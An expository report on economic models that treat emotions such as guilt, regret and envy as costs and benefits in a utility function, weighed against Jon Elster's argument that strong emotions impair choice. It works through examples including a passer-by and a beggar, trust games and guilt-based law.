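# Emotions as costs and benefits in a utility function, and Elster's objection

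## Utility, rational choice and emotion

Economists who bring emotions into their theories usually treat them as costs and benefits. Guilt is unpleasant, so an act that causes it carries a cost, like losing money, while pride counts as a gain. The person adds these feelings to everything else at stake and picks the option with the best total. This report calls that account the additive model. Jon Elster, a social theorist, accepts that emotions work this way but argues that strong emotions also impair the process of choosing, by distorting people's beliefs and rushing them into acting before they have found out enough. *Emotions and Economic Theory* (Elster, 1998) asks, among other things, how an emotion and self-interest combine to produce a decision when they conflict. Judging the dispute requires knowing what economists mean by utility, what Elster means by a rational choice, and what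 each side means by an emotion.

### Utility and expected utility

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes a person prefers. In *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, Ivan Moscati assigns 60,000 to a holiday in Greece and −7 to the loss of five euros, and warns that the meaning of such numbers is controversial.

On the most minimal reading, utility numbers only record a person's ranking of outcomes. Elster (2007), in *Explaining Social Behavior*, sets out the conditions this ranking must meet. It must be complete, meaning that for any two outcomes, the person prefers one or is indifferent. It must also be transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C. Someone who instead prefers C to A will pay a little to swap C for B, B for A and then A for C, and will repeat the cycle until they are ruined. A further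 condition, continuity, excludes goods so important that no amount of anything else can make up for the smallest loss of them. When preferences meet these conditions, "utility" is, in Elster's words, "a mere shorthand for preferences", and using the term does not require assuming that people accumulate a psychic substance.

A ranking of outcomes is not enough to choose between options when the outcomes depend on chance. Suppose option A leads to outcomes numbered 3 or 4, and option B to outcomes numbered 1 or 5, each with even odds. A averages 3.5 and B averages 3, so A looks better. Squaring the numbers keeps the four outcomes in the same order, but A now averages 12.5 and B averages 13, so B looks better.

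John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern got round this in 1944 by starting from preferences over gambles. Their method gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability at which the person is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with that probability and the worst otherwise. The method requires preferences to be consistent in certain ways. For instance, mixing two gambles with the same third gamble must not reverse the preference between them. The resulting numbers behave like temperatures. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the zero point and the size of a degree, but not which of two temperature gaps is larger or which of two cities is warmer on average.

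The expected utility of an option is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by its probability. Elster's example is a farmer choosing between two crops. The traditional crop is equally likely to give a good harvest, with utility 3, or a mediocre one, with utility 2. The modern crop is equally likely to give an excellent harvest, with utility 5, or a poor one, with utility 1.

- Traditional crop: ½ × 3 + ½ × 2 = 2.5
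- Modern crop: ½ × 5 + ½ × 1 = 3

So the farmer should plant the modern crop. Elster rejects the objection that a cautious farmer would want to avoid any risk of ending up at 1, because the utilities already include the farmer's caution. If someone is indifferent between 60 for certain and a 75 percent chance of 100 (with nothing otherwise), then 60 has a utility of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, which already reflects their dislike of risk. Subtracting something more for caution would count it twice. Similarly, if the farmer's dread of a bad harvest has already lowered the last number to 1, an economist cannot deduct it again.

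The theory has two uses that are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats it as an account of how people should choose, while economists have often used it to describe how people do choose. The additive model mostly describes choice, whereas Elster's claim that emotions impair choice requires a standard for choosing well.

### Utility as preference and utility as feeling

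The early utility theorists treated utility as a feeling. For Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, it was pleasure and the absence of pain. *Current Emotion Research in Economics* (Wälde and Moors, 2016) traces the same idea through William Stanley Jevons in 1871 and Francis Edgeworth in 1881. Pleasure was hard to measure, however, and Jevons himself thought that people could hardly conceive of a unit of it.

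Economists responded by dropping feelings from utility. In the standard history, as told in Bocconi University's *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras Really Cardinalists?*, Vilfredo Pareto began the move to using only preference rankings around 1900, and John Hicks completed it in 1939. Bruni and Sugden (2007) argue in *The road not taken* that Pareto also changed economics more broadly, from a field based on psychology to a separate science of rational choice. Paul Samuelson later worked from behaviour alone, so that a person "reveals" a preference for one bundle of goods by buying it when they could have afforded the other. Von Neumann and Morgenstern brought back numbers with meaningful sizes, but still derived them from choices. Feelings returned only with behavioural economics. In their 1982 work on regret, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden again treated utility as an experience of pleasure.

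*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) gives separate names to two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels. The paper's example is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. They therefore have equal decision utility for him, although their experienced utilities differ greatly.

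Amnesia is an extreme case, but Kahneman and colleagues argue that healthy people show the same gap. In a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute for half of them. The extra minute was uncomfortable, though for many patients it was less painful than the moments just before. These patients had more total discomfort but rated the whole procedure as less bad, apparently because people judge an episode by its worst moment and its end and largely ignore its length. The trial measured memories rather than choices, but in other experiments people generally chose to repeat the episode they remembered as less unpleasant, even when it exposed them to pain they could have avoided.

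The phrase "psychic cost" covers both how bad guilt feels and how much the prospect of guilt weighs against an act, but the second need not be proportional to the first. Elster retains the concept of felt intensity, which he calls "intrinsic utility", but concedes that nobody has found a reliable way to measure it. Utilities derived from a person's choices between gambles combine this intensity with the person's attitude to risk, and choices alone are not enough to separate the two.

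### Elster's three conditions for a rational act

Elster's standard of rationality is stricter than maximising expected utility with whatever beliefs one happens to hold.

1. The act must be the best means to what the person wants, given what the person believes.
2. The beliefs must fit the available evidence as closely as possible.
3. The person must have put the right amount of time, money and effort into gathering evidence, which rules out too much as well as too little.

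The requirement of best means is weak on its own. Someone who wants to kill a neighbour and believes that sticking a pin in a puppet will do it meets the requirement by sticking in the pin. Desires also need not be selfish or even stable, so a person who prefers A to B only under the influence of an emotion still acts rationally, by this standard, in choosing A. This concedes a lot to the additive model, so much of Elster's case has to rest on beliefs and evidence.

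Beliefs are rational if the person forms them by procedures that tend to yield true beliefs in the long run. Elster illustrates this with Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. A voter thinks it 60 percent likely that the prime minister is competent. Competent prime ministers produce good economic results 80 percent of the time and incompetent ones 30 percent. After one good result, the probability of competence should be (0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4), which is 80 percent. Two more good results would raise it to 97 percent. An infatuated supporter who jumps to 97 percent after the first result has formed the belief irrationally, even if every later act is sensible given that belief.

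How much evidence to gather depends on the stakes and on the time, effort and money it takes. It makes sense to investigate a house before buying it and to toss a coin between two equally expensive bottles of wine. Searching can go on too long. Elster cites a series of six cheap tests for intestinal cancer in which the first two were well worth doing, but the sixth cost about 47 million dollars for each additional case it detected. Sometimes the right amount of evidence to gather is close to none, as when a shape on the path may be a snake.

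Elster, however, does not call the leap away from the snake rational. It is adaptive and matches what a rational person would do, but it is a reflex, and on his account an act is rational only if the right beliefs and desires cause it. Similarly, a smoker's belief about the dangers of smoking would not be rational if it were accurate only because two opposite biases happened to cancel out. An economist who cares only about predicting behaviour does not need this causal requirement, and some of the disagreement about whether emotions impair choice will depend on whether one accepts it.

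Elster admits that the standard also has gaps. A berry picker in unfamiliar woods cannot work out exactly when to stop looking for a better patch. Searching for a few seconds is too little and searching until nightfall is too much, but no stopping point between those limits is irrational. Anyone who claims that anger cut a search short therefore needs a case in which the person clearly stopped too early.

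### What an emotion is

Elster lists six features of emotion that regularly go together: a triggering belief, bodily arousal, outward expression, an action tendency, an object, and valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is). He doesn't define emotion, and there is no agreed definition.

Anger starts from the belief that someone has behaved badly towards oneself, and guilt from the belief that one has behaved badly. Emotional arousal means changes in, for example, heart rate, blood pressure and breathing. Anger shows in a pale or flushed face and in an expression that people recognise across cultures. Guilt is not among the half-dozen emotions that Elster says have such an expression. Both emotions have an object, since people are angry with somebody or guilty about something, whereas hunger is not about anything. The two differ in valence, which matters for the additive model. Elster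 holds that emotions based on a bad opinion of oneself are always unpleasant, while those based on a bad opinion of others are more ambiguous. Guilt is therefore plainly a cost, but it is less obvious whether to enter anger as a cost, a benefit or some of each.

An action tendency is an urge to act in a particular way, which Elster describes as behaviour that has already begun to form. Angry people want the offender to suffer, while guilty people want to confess, to repair the harm or, failing that, to hurt themselves. Elster imagines a tax cheat who burns the money after finding that the authorities will not take an anonymous payment.

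Every item on the list has exceptions. People weep at films they know to be fiction, so the belief can be missing. The aesthetic emotions bring no urge to act. An electrode in the brain could apparently make someone sad or afraid with no object at all. Most emotions fade quickly, but a desire for revenge can last for years. Elster leaves open whether emotions form one natural class or only resemble each other, as whales resemble sharks but are mammals like bats. He argues that the features can explain behaviour wherever they occur. That seems fair for anger and guilt, but it means that a finding about anger may not hold for guilt.

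### Anticipated, immediate and incidental emotions

It also matters when the emotion occurs. Rick and Loewenstein (2008), in *The Role of Emotion in Economic Behavior*, imagine an investor, Laura, who is deciding whether to buy a stock. She may think about how disappointed she would be if she bought it and the price fell. That is an anticipated emotion, and while she is choosing it is only a thought about a later feeling. She may also feel afraid right now, as she pictures the loss. That is an immediate emotion, one she has during the choice. And she may be in a certain mood because of the television programme playing while she rings her broker. That is an incidental emotion: she feels it while choosing, but its cause has nothing to do with the stock. (Some writers, Wälde and Moors among them, call emotions like Laura's present fear "anticipatory", which is confusingly close to "anticipated".)

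Anticipated emotions fit easily into utility theory. A person may assign a higher utility to dinner at an Italian restaurant than at a French one because she expects to be happier there. That forecast can be wrong. Rick and Loewenstein describe a 2004 experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues in which people leaving a subway station predicted they would feel more regret at missing a train by one minute than by five. Among people who had just missed a train, the margin made no difference to their regret. An economist needs only the forecast to predict a choice, but also needs to know how the person actually felt to judge whether the choice was good for her.

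Immediate fear about the stock is harder to fit into a utility function. Laura might learn from it how badly she would take a loss, but economists normally assume that people already know their own tastes. Incidental emotions are the hardest to fit, because by definition they have no bearing on what the options will bring. David Hirshleifer and Tyler Shumway found that stock returns in 26 countries between 1982 and 1997 were higher when there was more sunshine than usual for the season, and suspected that investors had mistaken a good mood for good economic prospects. But market data cannot show what investors were thinking. Sunshine might instead have made them more willing to bear risk, which would be a change in their preferences rather than a mistake about the economy.

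The same ambiguity appears in Elster's farmer example if we suppose the farmer is angry with the merchant who sells the modern seed. Dealing with the merchant may be so unpleasant that it lowers the utility of either harvest from that seed by 1. The modern crop is then worth 4 or 0, its average drops from 3 to 2, and the farmer sensibly stays with the traditional crop at 2.5. Alternatively, the anger may leave the utilities unchanged but make the farmer distrust the seed, so that an excellent harvest seems only 30 percent likely when the evidence still points to 50 percent. The farmer then calculates an average of 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2 and again chooses the traditional crop.

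Anger can affect a farmer's decision in two ways, which a neighbour could not tell apart by looking at the field. It plays a payoff role when it changes how good the options are for the farmer, who then chooses well among them. It plays a choice role when it leaves the value of the options unchanged but makes the farmer choose worse. Both sides of the dispute accept that emotions can play a payoff role, but they disagree about whether emotions also affect how well a person chooses.

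## Emotions as terms added to utility

Gary Becker probably did more than any other economist to extend utility theory to subjects outside ordinary markets, such as crime, discrimination and the family. He allowed that people might want almost anything, and assumed that they pursue it as effectively as they can. In *The Economic Way of Looking at Behavior*, for example, he explains discrimination by widening people's preferences to include prejudice and hatred of particular groups, while still assuming that they maximise their utility. The additive model treats guilt the same way. Its best-known illustration, a passer-by who meets a beggar, comes from Becker's *Spouses and Beggars* (1996).

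### The beggar and the passer-by

In Elster's account, as Saha (2017) summarises it in *Decision Making in Economics*, the guilt a passer-by feels at the sight of a beggar is a cost in itself, even to someone with no money to give. The guilt also leads someone who has money to give some away, up to the point where keeping another unit is worth as much to them as the reduction in guilt from giving it.

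Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the passer-by has 100 units of money, thinks that 20 would be a decent gift, and feels guilt that grows with the square of any shortfall. If the gift is x, then:

utility = 100 − x − (20 − x)²/20

| Gift | Money left | Guilt left | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 5 | 95 | 11.25 | 83.75 |
| 10 | 90 | 5 | 85 |
| 15 | 85 | 1.25 | 83.75 |
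| 20 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The first unit given removes almost 2 units of guilt, so it is well worth giving. The tenth removes 1.05 and the eleventh only 0.95, which is less than the unit costs. The passer-by therefore gives 10 and is left with 5 units of guilt. Only this leftover guilt appears in the formula, which makes it an anticipated emotion. The pang the passer-by feels on first seeing the beggar matters only as a sign of how much guilt each gift would leave.

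With the same numbers, the passer-by would rather not meet the beggar at all. Someone who crosses the street in time keeps all 100 units and feels no guilt, so crossing is worthwhile if the detour lowers utility by less than 15 units, which is the gift of 10 plus the 5 units of guilt that would remain after giving. This prediction separates guilt from simple generosity, because a person who gives for the pleasure of giving should be glad of the opportunity. Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017) found instead that many supermarket shoppers went out of their way to avoid a charity collector who asked them for money.

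Raising the price of relieving guilt can reduce giving and increase avoidance. Suppose a middleman takes half of every gift, and the passer-by's guilt depends on what the beggar actually gets. The guilt term becomes (20 − x/2)²/20. The first unit given now removes slightly less than one unit of guilt, so the best gift falls from 10 to 0. Utility falls to 80, and the passer-by would now accept a detour costing up to 20.

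Other people's gifts can also replace the passer-by's own, unit for unit. If the city has already given the beggar 10, the guilt term is (10 − x)²/20, and the passer-by gives nothing. But this again assumes that guilt depends on what the beggar receives. If the passer-by feels guilty about not sacrificing enough, neither the grant nor the middleman makes any difference. The additive model gives sharp predictions only after an economist has decided what the guilt is about, and nothing in the model helps to decide that.

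### What it means to add guilt to money

Subtracting guilt from money has implications that an economist may not want. Jensen and Kozlovskaya (2016) worked out exactly what they are in *A Representation Theorem for Guilt Aversion*. They consider people choosing between combinations of money m and guilt G. (They measure guilt by how far someone falls short of what another person expected, but this argument does not depend on that.) If a person likes two combinations equally, and one has more money and more guilt than the other, the extra money divided by the extra guilt is what they call the "price of a clear conscience".

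They prove that the formula

utility = m − θG

where θ measures how sensitive the person is to guilt, fits someone's preferences if and only if this price is always the same. (They also assume that the preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that the person wants more money and less guilt.) So a millionaire would pay no more than a student to remove a given amount of guilt. The beggar example has this form, with θ equal to 1, and a passer-by with 1,000 units of money would also give exactly 10.

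Jensen and Kozlovskaya think it more realistic that richer people will pay more for a clear conscience. If the price rises in proportion to income, the formula becomes:

utility = log m − θG

Someone with twice the money will then pay twice as much to remove the same guilt. If we set θ so that a passer-by with 100 units still gives 10, one with 1,000 gives about 19.

Both formulas still keep money and guilt in separate terms, so they assume that an extra unit of guilt does the same harm however much money the person has. This assumption fails for someone whose guilt spoils an expensive dinner more than a cheap one. An economist can handle that case by multiplying the value of money by a factor that depends on guilt, instead of subtracting guilt from it. Guilt would still affect only the payoff, so a failure of strict addition would not by itself support Elster.

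### Regret

Guilt about a beggar attaches to something the person did or failed to do. Regret, as economists model it, depends on a comparison with what would have happened after a different choice. David Bell published a theory of this kind in 1982, as did Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, working independently. In Loomes and Sugden's version, someone who gets x after passing up y has a modified utility of:

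c(x) + R(c(x) − c(y))

Here c(x) is how good x would be if the person had received it without choosing it. R is negative when y would have been better (regret) and positive when y would have been worse (which Loomes and Sugden call rejoicing). The person weights the modified utilities by their probabilities and chooses the option with the highest average. Bell's formula has the same structure.

Suppose Laura, the investor, is considering a stock that is equally likely to gain or lose 10, while holding cash yields 0. Missing out on d units causes her regret of d²/20, and she never rejoices. If she buys, she ends up with either 10 or −10 − 5 = −15, which averages −2.5. If she holds cash and the stock rises, her regret is 5. If it falls, she has no regret. Holding cash therefore also averages −2.5, and she is indifferent. But if she could be sure of never hearing what the stock did, cash would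 be worth 0 and she would prefer it. Like the passer-by who crosses the street, she gains by avoiding what would trigger the emotion. An economist who left regret out of the formula could not explain why news about an option Laura had turned down should affect her choice.

Loomes and Sugden used the theory to explain several patterns that expected utility theory handles badly, such as the fact that the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. It has a stranger consequence as well. Consider three gambles, each of which pays according to which of three equally likely events occurs:

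| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 10 |

All three offer the same prizes at the same odds, so expected utility theory implies indifference between them. But someone with Laura's regret chooses A over B. Choosing A means missing out on 10 in two of the events, for a total regret of 5 + 5 = 10, while choosing B means missing out on 20 in one event, for a regret of 20. By the same arithmetic, they choose B over C and C over A.

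These preferences go in a circle, so they violate transitivity, even though the person maximises correctly in each choice. Loomes and Sugden accepted such cycles but argued that they were not irrational, since the experience of getting A depends on what one turned down. That seems a fair reply, but it means that a utility function has to rank pairs made up of a prize and a missed alternative, rather than prizes alone. Adding an emotion can therefore preserve maximisation while giving up some of the consistency that made utility attractive to economists.

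### Inequality, guilt and envy

In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for people who dislike unequal outcomes. With two people, where the first receives x₁ and the second x₂, the first person's utility is:

x₁ − α × max(x₂ − x₁, 0) − β × max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

The term with α applies when the first person has less than the other, and the term with β applies when they have more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α, so being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. They also assume that β is less than 1, so nobody would throw away money just to reduce their own lead.

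This explains why people turn down money in the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Suppose the responder has an α of 1 and the proposer offers 20 out of 100. Accepting gives a utility of 20 − (80 − 20) = −40, while rejecting gives 0, so the responder rejects. With this α, the responder rejects any offer below a third of the total.

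The β term explains gifts, though less well. Consider someone who can share 100 units with a stranger who has no say in the split. Each unit given lowers the giver's own payoff by 1 but narrows the gap by 2, so giving improves their utility only if β is greater than one half. Someone with a β of 0.6 gives half, and someone with a β of 0.4 gives nothing. Many people in experiments give something in between. Fehr and Schmidt pointed out that the model could allow for this with a curved penalty, which grows disproportionately for large gaps. The beggar example has a penalty of that kind, which is why the passer-by stops halfway to the decent gift.

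Economists often call α "envy" and β "guilt", but Fehr and Schmidt's formula does not depend on that interpretation. Wälde (2016), in *Emotion Research in Economics*, notes that some idea of a feeling is visible in the background of fairness models but is not studied in them. Calling β guilt also fits badly with Elster's description, in which guilt starts from the belief that one has behaved badly, because the β term applies in full to someone who is simply luckier than a stranger. A responder who rejects 20 might be envious of the proposer's 80 or angry at the insult. The formula depends only on who ends up with what, so it predicts the same rejection if a computer picked the split at random, even though this would presumably remove much of the reason for anger. Good predictions in the ultimatum game therefore support the claim that people give up money in response to unequal outcomes, but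 they do not show which emotion is responsible.

### How much guilt a society should want

If guilt works like a price, it makes sense to ask what the right price would be. Kaplow and Shavell (2007), in *Moral Rules, the Moral Sentiments, and Behavior*, imagine a planner who can instil guilt and virtue in a population and wants to maximise its welfare. By virtue they mean the pleasant feeling of having behaved well. A person who acts gains u from the act itself, harms others by h and feels guilt g, while a person who refrains feels virtue v. So people act only if u − g > v, or:

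u > g + v

Guilt of 10 deters an act as well as virtue of 10, or 5 of each, but only people who break the rule feel the guilt, and only those who keep it feel the virtue. Kaplow and Shavell argue that people have a limited capacity for both, since feelings weaken with repetition, so the planner should prefer whichever sentiment fewer people will feel. Suppose 95 people out of 100 would obey a rule backed by a sentiment of strength 10. Guilt would then use up 50 units of feeling, and virtue 950. If only five would obey, these figures are reversed. So guilt suits rules that most people keep, such as not pushing into a queue, while virtue suits unusual sacrifices. This matches ordinary morality fairly well. People who wait their turn do not feel especially virtuous, and few people feel constantly guilty for not having given away most of their wealth.

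The planner also has to instil guilt by category, because children can learn "do not lie" but not a separate level of guilt for every possible lie. As a result, some people will refrain from harmless or even useful lies, and others will tell useful lies and feel guilty.

Guilt differs from a tax in that the suffering it causes benefits nobody, whereas someone else receives the money from a tax. In another invented example, ten people can each commit an act that harms others by 10. Nine would gain 5 from it and one would gain 11, so only the last person's act does more good than harm. Under the textbook remedy, a tax equal to the harm, the nine refrain and the tenth acts and pays 10. The tax is only a transfer, so society gains 11 − 10 = 1. Guilt of 10 leads to the same choices, but the tenth person's suffering brings the total to 11 − 10 − 10 = −9. Raising the guilt to 11 stops the tenth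 person too and brings the total to 0, which is the best guilt can do here, even though it prevents a useful act. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that the best level of guilt may be higher than the harm an act causes, because if guilt is strong enough to deter everyone, nobody has to feel it. They add that in other cases a milder level will be best, because of the effort of instilling guilt or the limits on how much people can feel.

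The fit with ordinary morality gives the additive model only modest support. Kaplow and Shavell themselves expect only a rough match, since evolution favours the spread of genes rather than welfare, and parents mostly care about their own families. Moral codes could also have developed the same pattern for other reasons, perhaps because people notice rare behaviour and ignore common behaviour.

### Guilt and the law

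Ayres, Bankman and Hemel (2025), in *The Law and Economics of Guilt and Shame*, apply the same accounting to legislation. Their example is littering. People feel some guilt about it whether or not it is illegal (G_ind), and some additional guilt if it breaks a law (G_dep). If B is the benefit of littering to the person who does it, P the probability that the police catch them and F the fine, people litter when:

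B > G_ind + G_dep + P × F

Shame would enter in a similar way, but it requires an audience, so Ayres and colleagues multiply it by the chance that somebody notices.

Should a legislature ban littering if nobody will enforce the ban? Ayres and colleagues work through a case in which littering is worth 3 to the litterer and costs others 6, the law costs 1 to pass, and breaking it adds 1 unit of guilt. The answer depends on how guilty people already feel:

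| Guilt without the law | Behaviour without the law | Behaviour with the law | Effect of the law on welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People litter | People litter and feel guiltier | −2 |
| 2 | People litter | People stop | +4 |
| 4 | Nobody litters | Nobody litters | −1 |

The law makes litterers feel worse without stopping them if their existing guilt is weak, and it is unnecessary if that guilt is strong. Between these cases, the law adds just enough guilt to stop people littering, which spares them the guilt they used to feel about it.

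Enforcement follows a similar pattern. In another of their examples, the fine is 5 and each unit of spending on enforcement raises the chance of detection by 10 percentage points. If total guilt is below 1, the budget needed to stop littering exceeds the harm and guilt that littering causes, so the state should spend nothing. When guilt is 1, a budget of 4 is just enough to deter people and just worth spending. The necessary budget shrinks as guilt rises further, and it reaches zero when guilt is 3, because guilt alone is then enough to deter people.

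The approach can lead to odd advice. Ayres and colleagues mention reports that about half of New York City's bus riders do not pay the fare. The usual responses are higher fines and more inspectors, but Ayres and colleagues point out that dropping the fare requirement would also end the violations and riders' guilt about them. They don't claim this would be the best policy. To find out, the city would have to measure riders' guilt on the same scale as fares and wages, which nobody knows how to do reliably. Fare dodgers may not feel much guilt anyway. Ayres and colleagues also acknowledge that a law can weaken guilt rather than add to it, which would reverse several of their conclusions.

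### Whether avoiding guilt makes people better off

Economists usually infer what is good for people from what they choose. If the passer-by gives up 12 to cross the street, it seems to follow that beggars make the passer-by worse off. In one field experiment on charity collectors, economists gave households a "do not disturb" option and concluded from its use that door-to-door collections reduce donors' welfare.

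Noor and Ren (2022), in *Temptation and Guilt*, dispute this inference. They point out that crossing the street to avoid a request can itself make a person feel guilty, whereas avoiding most other unpleasant experiences, such as risk, does not bring on the experience avoided. Noor and Ren argue that if people thought it right to spare themselves the guilt, crossing would not trouble them. They therefore treat the wish to avoid guilt as a temptation, like the wish to keep the money.

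In their model, each option has a value u by the person's own standards and a value v as a temptation, and the person picks the option with the highest u + v. Suppose giving has a u of 10 and a v of 0, while keeping the money has a u of 0 and a v of 15. Facing the collector, the person keeps the money and feels guilty because a better act was available. On the other side of the street no better act is available, so the person can keep the money without guilt. This makes crossing tempting, even though it leaves the person further from what they think they should do. On this reading, collectors may be doing people a favour by helping them live up to their own standards.

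Noor and Ren do not claim to know which reading is correct for the "do not disturb" households. They suggest finding out from choices that people make well in advance, when temptation is weaker. A workaholic may silence the phone this evening to work without feeling guilty about friends, but still arrange to see those friends next month. This method works only if temptation is weaker when people choose in advance, which Noor and Ren assume rather than test. Even so, their argument shows that an economist can predict someone's avoidance perfectly and still be wrong about what is good for that person. This can happen without any failure of reasoning, since the person in the model foresees the guilt and the temptation correctly.

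### The assumption that people still choose well

All these models add emotion to the utility function and leave the rest of the choice process unchanged. They assume that the passer-by knows how much guilt would remain after each possible gift, notices the beggar in time to cross, and compares the options correctly while already feeling guilty. This assumption comes from the method, which explains behaviour by changing what people want while holding fixed how well they pursue it. Becker and his successors do not argue that emotional people can choose this way.

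Kaplow and Shavell state that their analysis does not depend on whether moral feelings are psychologically distinct from other sources of utility. That is reasonable if guilt affects behaviour only by making some acts less attractive. But when they defend the assumption that morality works by broad categories, they argue that moral emotions must be largely automatic, because people who stopped to assess each case would talk themselves out of feeling guilty when it suited them. In this argument, self-interest distorts people's judgement of what they have done, an effect that their equations do not include.

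Allowing for mistakes does not necessarily change this. *Regret, Uncertainty, and Bounded Rationality in Norm-Driven Decisions* (Charalambous, 2025) simulates people who decide each season whether to get vaccinated. Regret adjusts the payoffs by η₁x^η₂, where x is the size of the shortfall, η₁ sets how strong regret is, and η₂ sets how fast it grows with x. The simulated people do not always choose the better option. If vaccination has a utility advantage of ΔU, they get vaccinated with probability 1/(1 + e^(−ΔU/k)), so a higher k makes their choices more random. Fear changes how much weight they give to payoffs and to social norms. Both emotions therefore affect what these people are trying to achieve, but neither changes k.

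The assumption matters most when someone does something extreme. Suppose the passer-by hands over 20 units. With the original numbers this gives a utility of 80, no better than giving nothing and 5 below the best available, so guilt would have pushed the passer-by into a mistake. But an economist can instead replace the 20 in the guilt term with 30, so that the passer-by thinks 30 is a decent gift. Giving 20 then maximises utility, so it was not a mistake. A friend's advice to give less would have helped the passer-by if the first account is right, but made things worse if the second is. The additive model leads economists to favour the second account before they have looked for evidence about how the passer-by decided.

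## Emotional payoffs that depend on beliefs

Most of the formulas so far make utility depend on what people receive, or on what they would have received after a different choice. Some emotions also depend on what people expected. Few people are disappointed today at not having won a million dollars, but a poker player who was almost sure of winning that sum would be disappointed if the opponent then drew a lucky card. To include such feelings, an economist needs belief-dependent utility, which depends on what people believe or expect as well as on what happens.

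### Why outcomes are not enough

In 1989 the economists John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti developed psychological game theory, a framework for emotional payoffs that depend on beliefs. In their opening example, a woman chooses whether to send a friend flowers or chocolates. He likes both equally, but she enjoys surprising him, so she sends whichever she thinks he isn't expecting.

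No pair of fixed numbers, one for flowers and one for chocolates, can describe her preferences. If flowers had the higher number, she would send them even when he expected them. If the numbers were equal, she would not care which she sent, even when only one would surprise him. As soon as he became sure of her choice, she would want to change it. The situation is stable only when she picks at random and he thinks each gift is equally likely.

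Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, survey the field that grew from this example, including much of their own work. In one of their simplest cases, a traveller tips a taxi driver. She loses θ units of utility for every unit by which the tip falls short of what she thinks the driver expects. If θ is greater than 1, she gives exactly that amount, because she would lose more utility from guilt than she would gain from keeping the money. The same person may therefore tip well in one country and not at all in another, depending on what she thinks drivers there expect.

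In the beggar example, an economist had to decide what counted as a decent gift, whereas here the driver's expectation determines that. This works only if people regard the expectation as reasonable. Battigalli and Dufwenberg admit that the traveller might want to give nothing if the driver expected everything in her wallet.

### Guilt in a trust game

Battigalli and Dufwenberg's *Guilt in Games* (2007) extended this idea to any situation in which one person can let another down. A common application is a trust game. Player A decides whether to trust player B, and if A does, B can share the proceeds or keep them.

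| What happens | A receives | B receives |
|---|---|---|
| A does not trust B | 5 | 5 |
| A trusts and B shares | 10 | 10 |
| A trusts and B keeps | 0 | 14 |

If B cared only about money, B would keep it. A would foresee this and refuse to trust, so each would get 5 when they could have had 10.

Now suppose B feels guilt equal to θ times the amount by which A's payoff falls short of what A expected. B cannot observe A's expectation and has to estimate it. Let β be B's estimate of the probability that A assigned to B sharing. By this estimate, A expected an average payoff of 10β. If B keeps the money, A gets 0, which is 10β less than expected. If B shares, A gets 10, which is at least as much as A expected, so B feels no guilt.

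- Utility of sharing: 10
- Utility of keeping: 14 − 10θβ

So B shares when 10θβ is at least 4. With θ = 0.5, β must be at least 0.8. If B is sure that A expected B to share, keeping is worth 14 − 5 = 9, and B shares. If B thinks A saw the odds as even, keeping is worth 14 − 2.5 = 11.5, and B keeps. The money and B's sensitivity to guilt are the same in both cases, so assigning a single utility to the outcome "A gets 0 and B gets 14" can't explain both choices.

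Expectations in this game can be self-fulfilling. If both players are sure that B will share, B shares to avoid guilt, and A is right to trust. If both are sure that B will keep, B would feel no guilt about keeping, so B keeps and A is right not to trust. Even an economist who knew the payoffs and θ exactly could not tell which of these would happen.

B can, however, infer from A's trust that A thought sharing was more than 50 percent likely, since otherwise trusting would be worth no more to A than the safe 5. If θ is above 0.8, a β of one half is enough to make B share, so A can safely trust. If θ is below 0.4, B keeps the money even if A was certain that B would share. Between these values, B's choice depends on β. A promise can help here, because if A believes B's promise to share and B knows this, β rises and B would feel guiltier about breaking it.

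Guilt in this model is purely a payoff. Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe their guilt models as "all about valence", with no action tendency. B may never feel guilt, because sharing the money avoids it. If B keeps the money, B feels guilty but has no urge to confess or make amends. Elster's tax cheat would have no reason to burn the money in this model, because burning it would leave the cheat poorer without making up anyone else's loss.

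Battigalli and Dufwenberg also model people who mind being blamed. In their example, Ann and Bob can each steal 2 dollars from Cleo, who expects neither to do so and will see only that her money has gone. Suppose θ is 1.5. If Ann minds letting Cleo down, she would feel 1.5 × 2 = 3 units of guilt for stealing, which outweighs the 2 dollars, so she doesn't steal. If she minds only Cleo's blame, and Cleo would suspect her and Bob equally, she would feel only 1.5 units, so she steals. The second feeling seems closer to shame, since it depends on what an observer can work out.

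### Experiments on guilt aversion

*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) tested the theory with a trust game in which B chose whether to roll a die. If B rolled, B got 10 dollars, and A got 12 dollars with a probability of 5/6 and nothing otherwise. If B didn't roll, B got 14 dollars and A got nothing. A saw only their own payoff. *Trust and Guilt Aversion* (Battigalli, 2025) points out that A could therefore attribute a payoff of zero to bad luck.

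Each A guessed what share of Bs would roll, and each B guessed A's answer. Without messages, Bs who rolled put A's guess at 54.2 percent on average, and Bs who did not roll put it at 39.6 percent, as guilt aversion implies. Cooperation also increased when Bs could make promises. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a rerun with stricter anonymity, with results statistically indistinguishable from the original. Fear of what an onlooker might think therefore does not seem to explain why people kept their promises.

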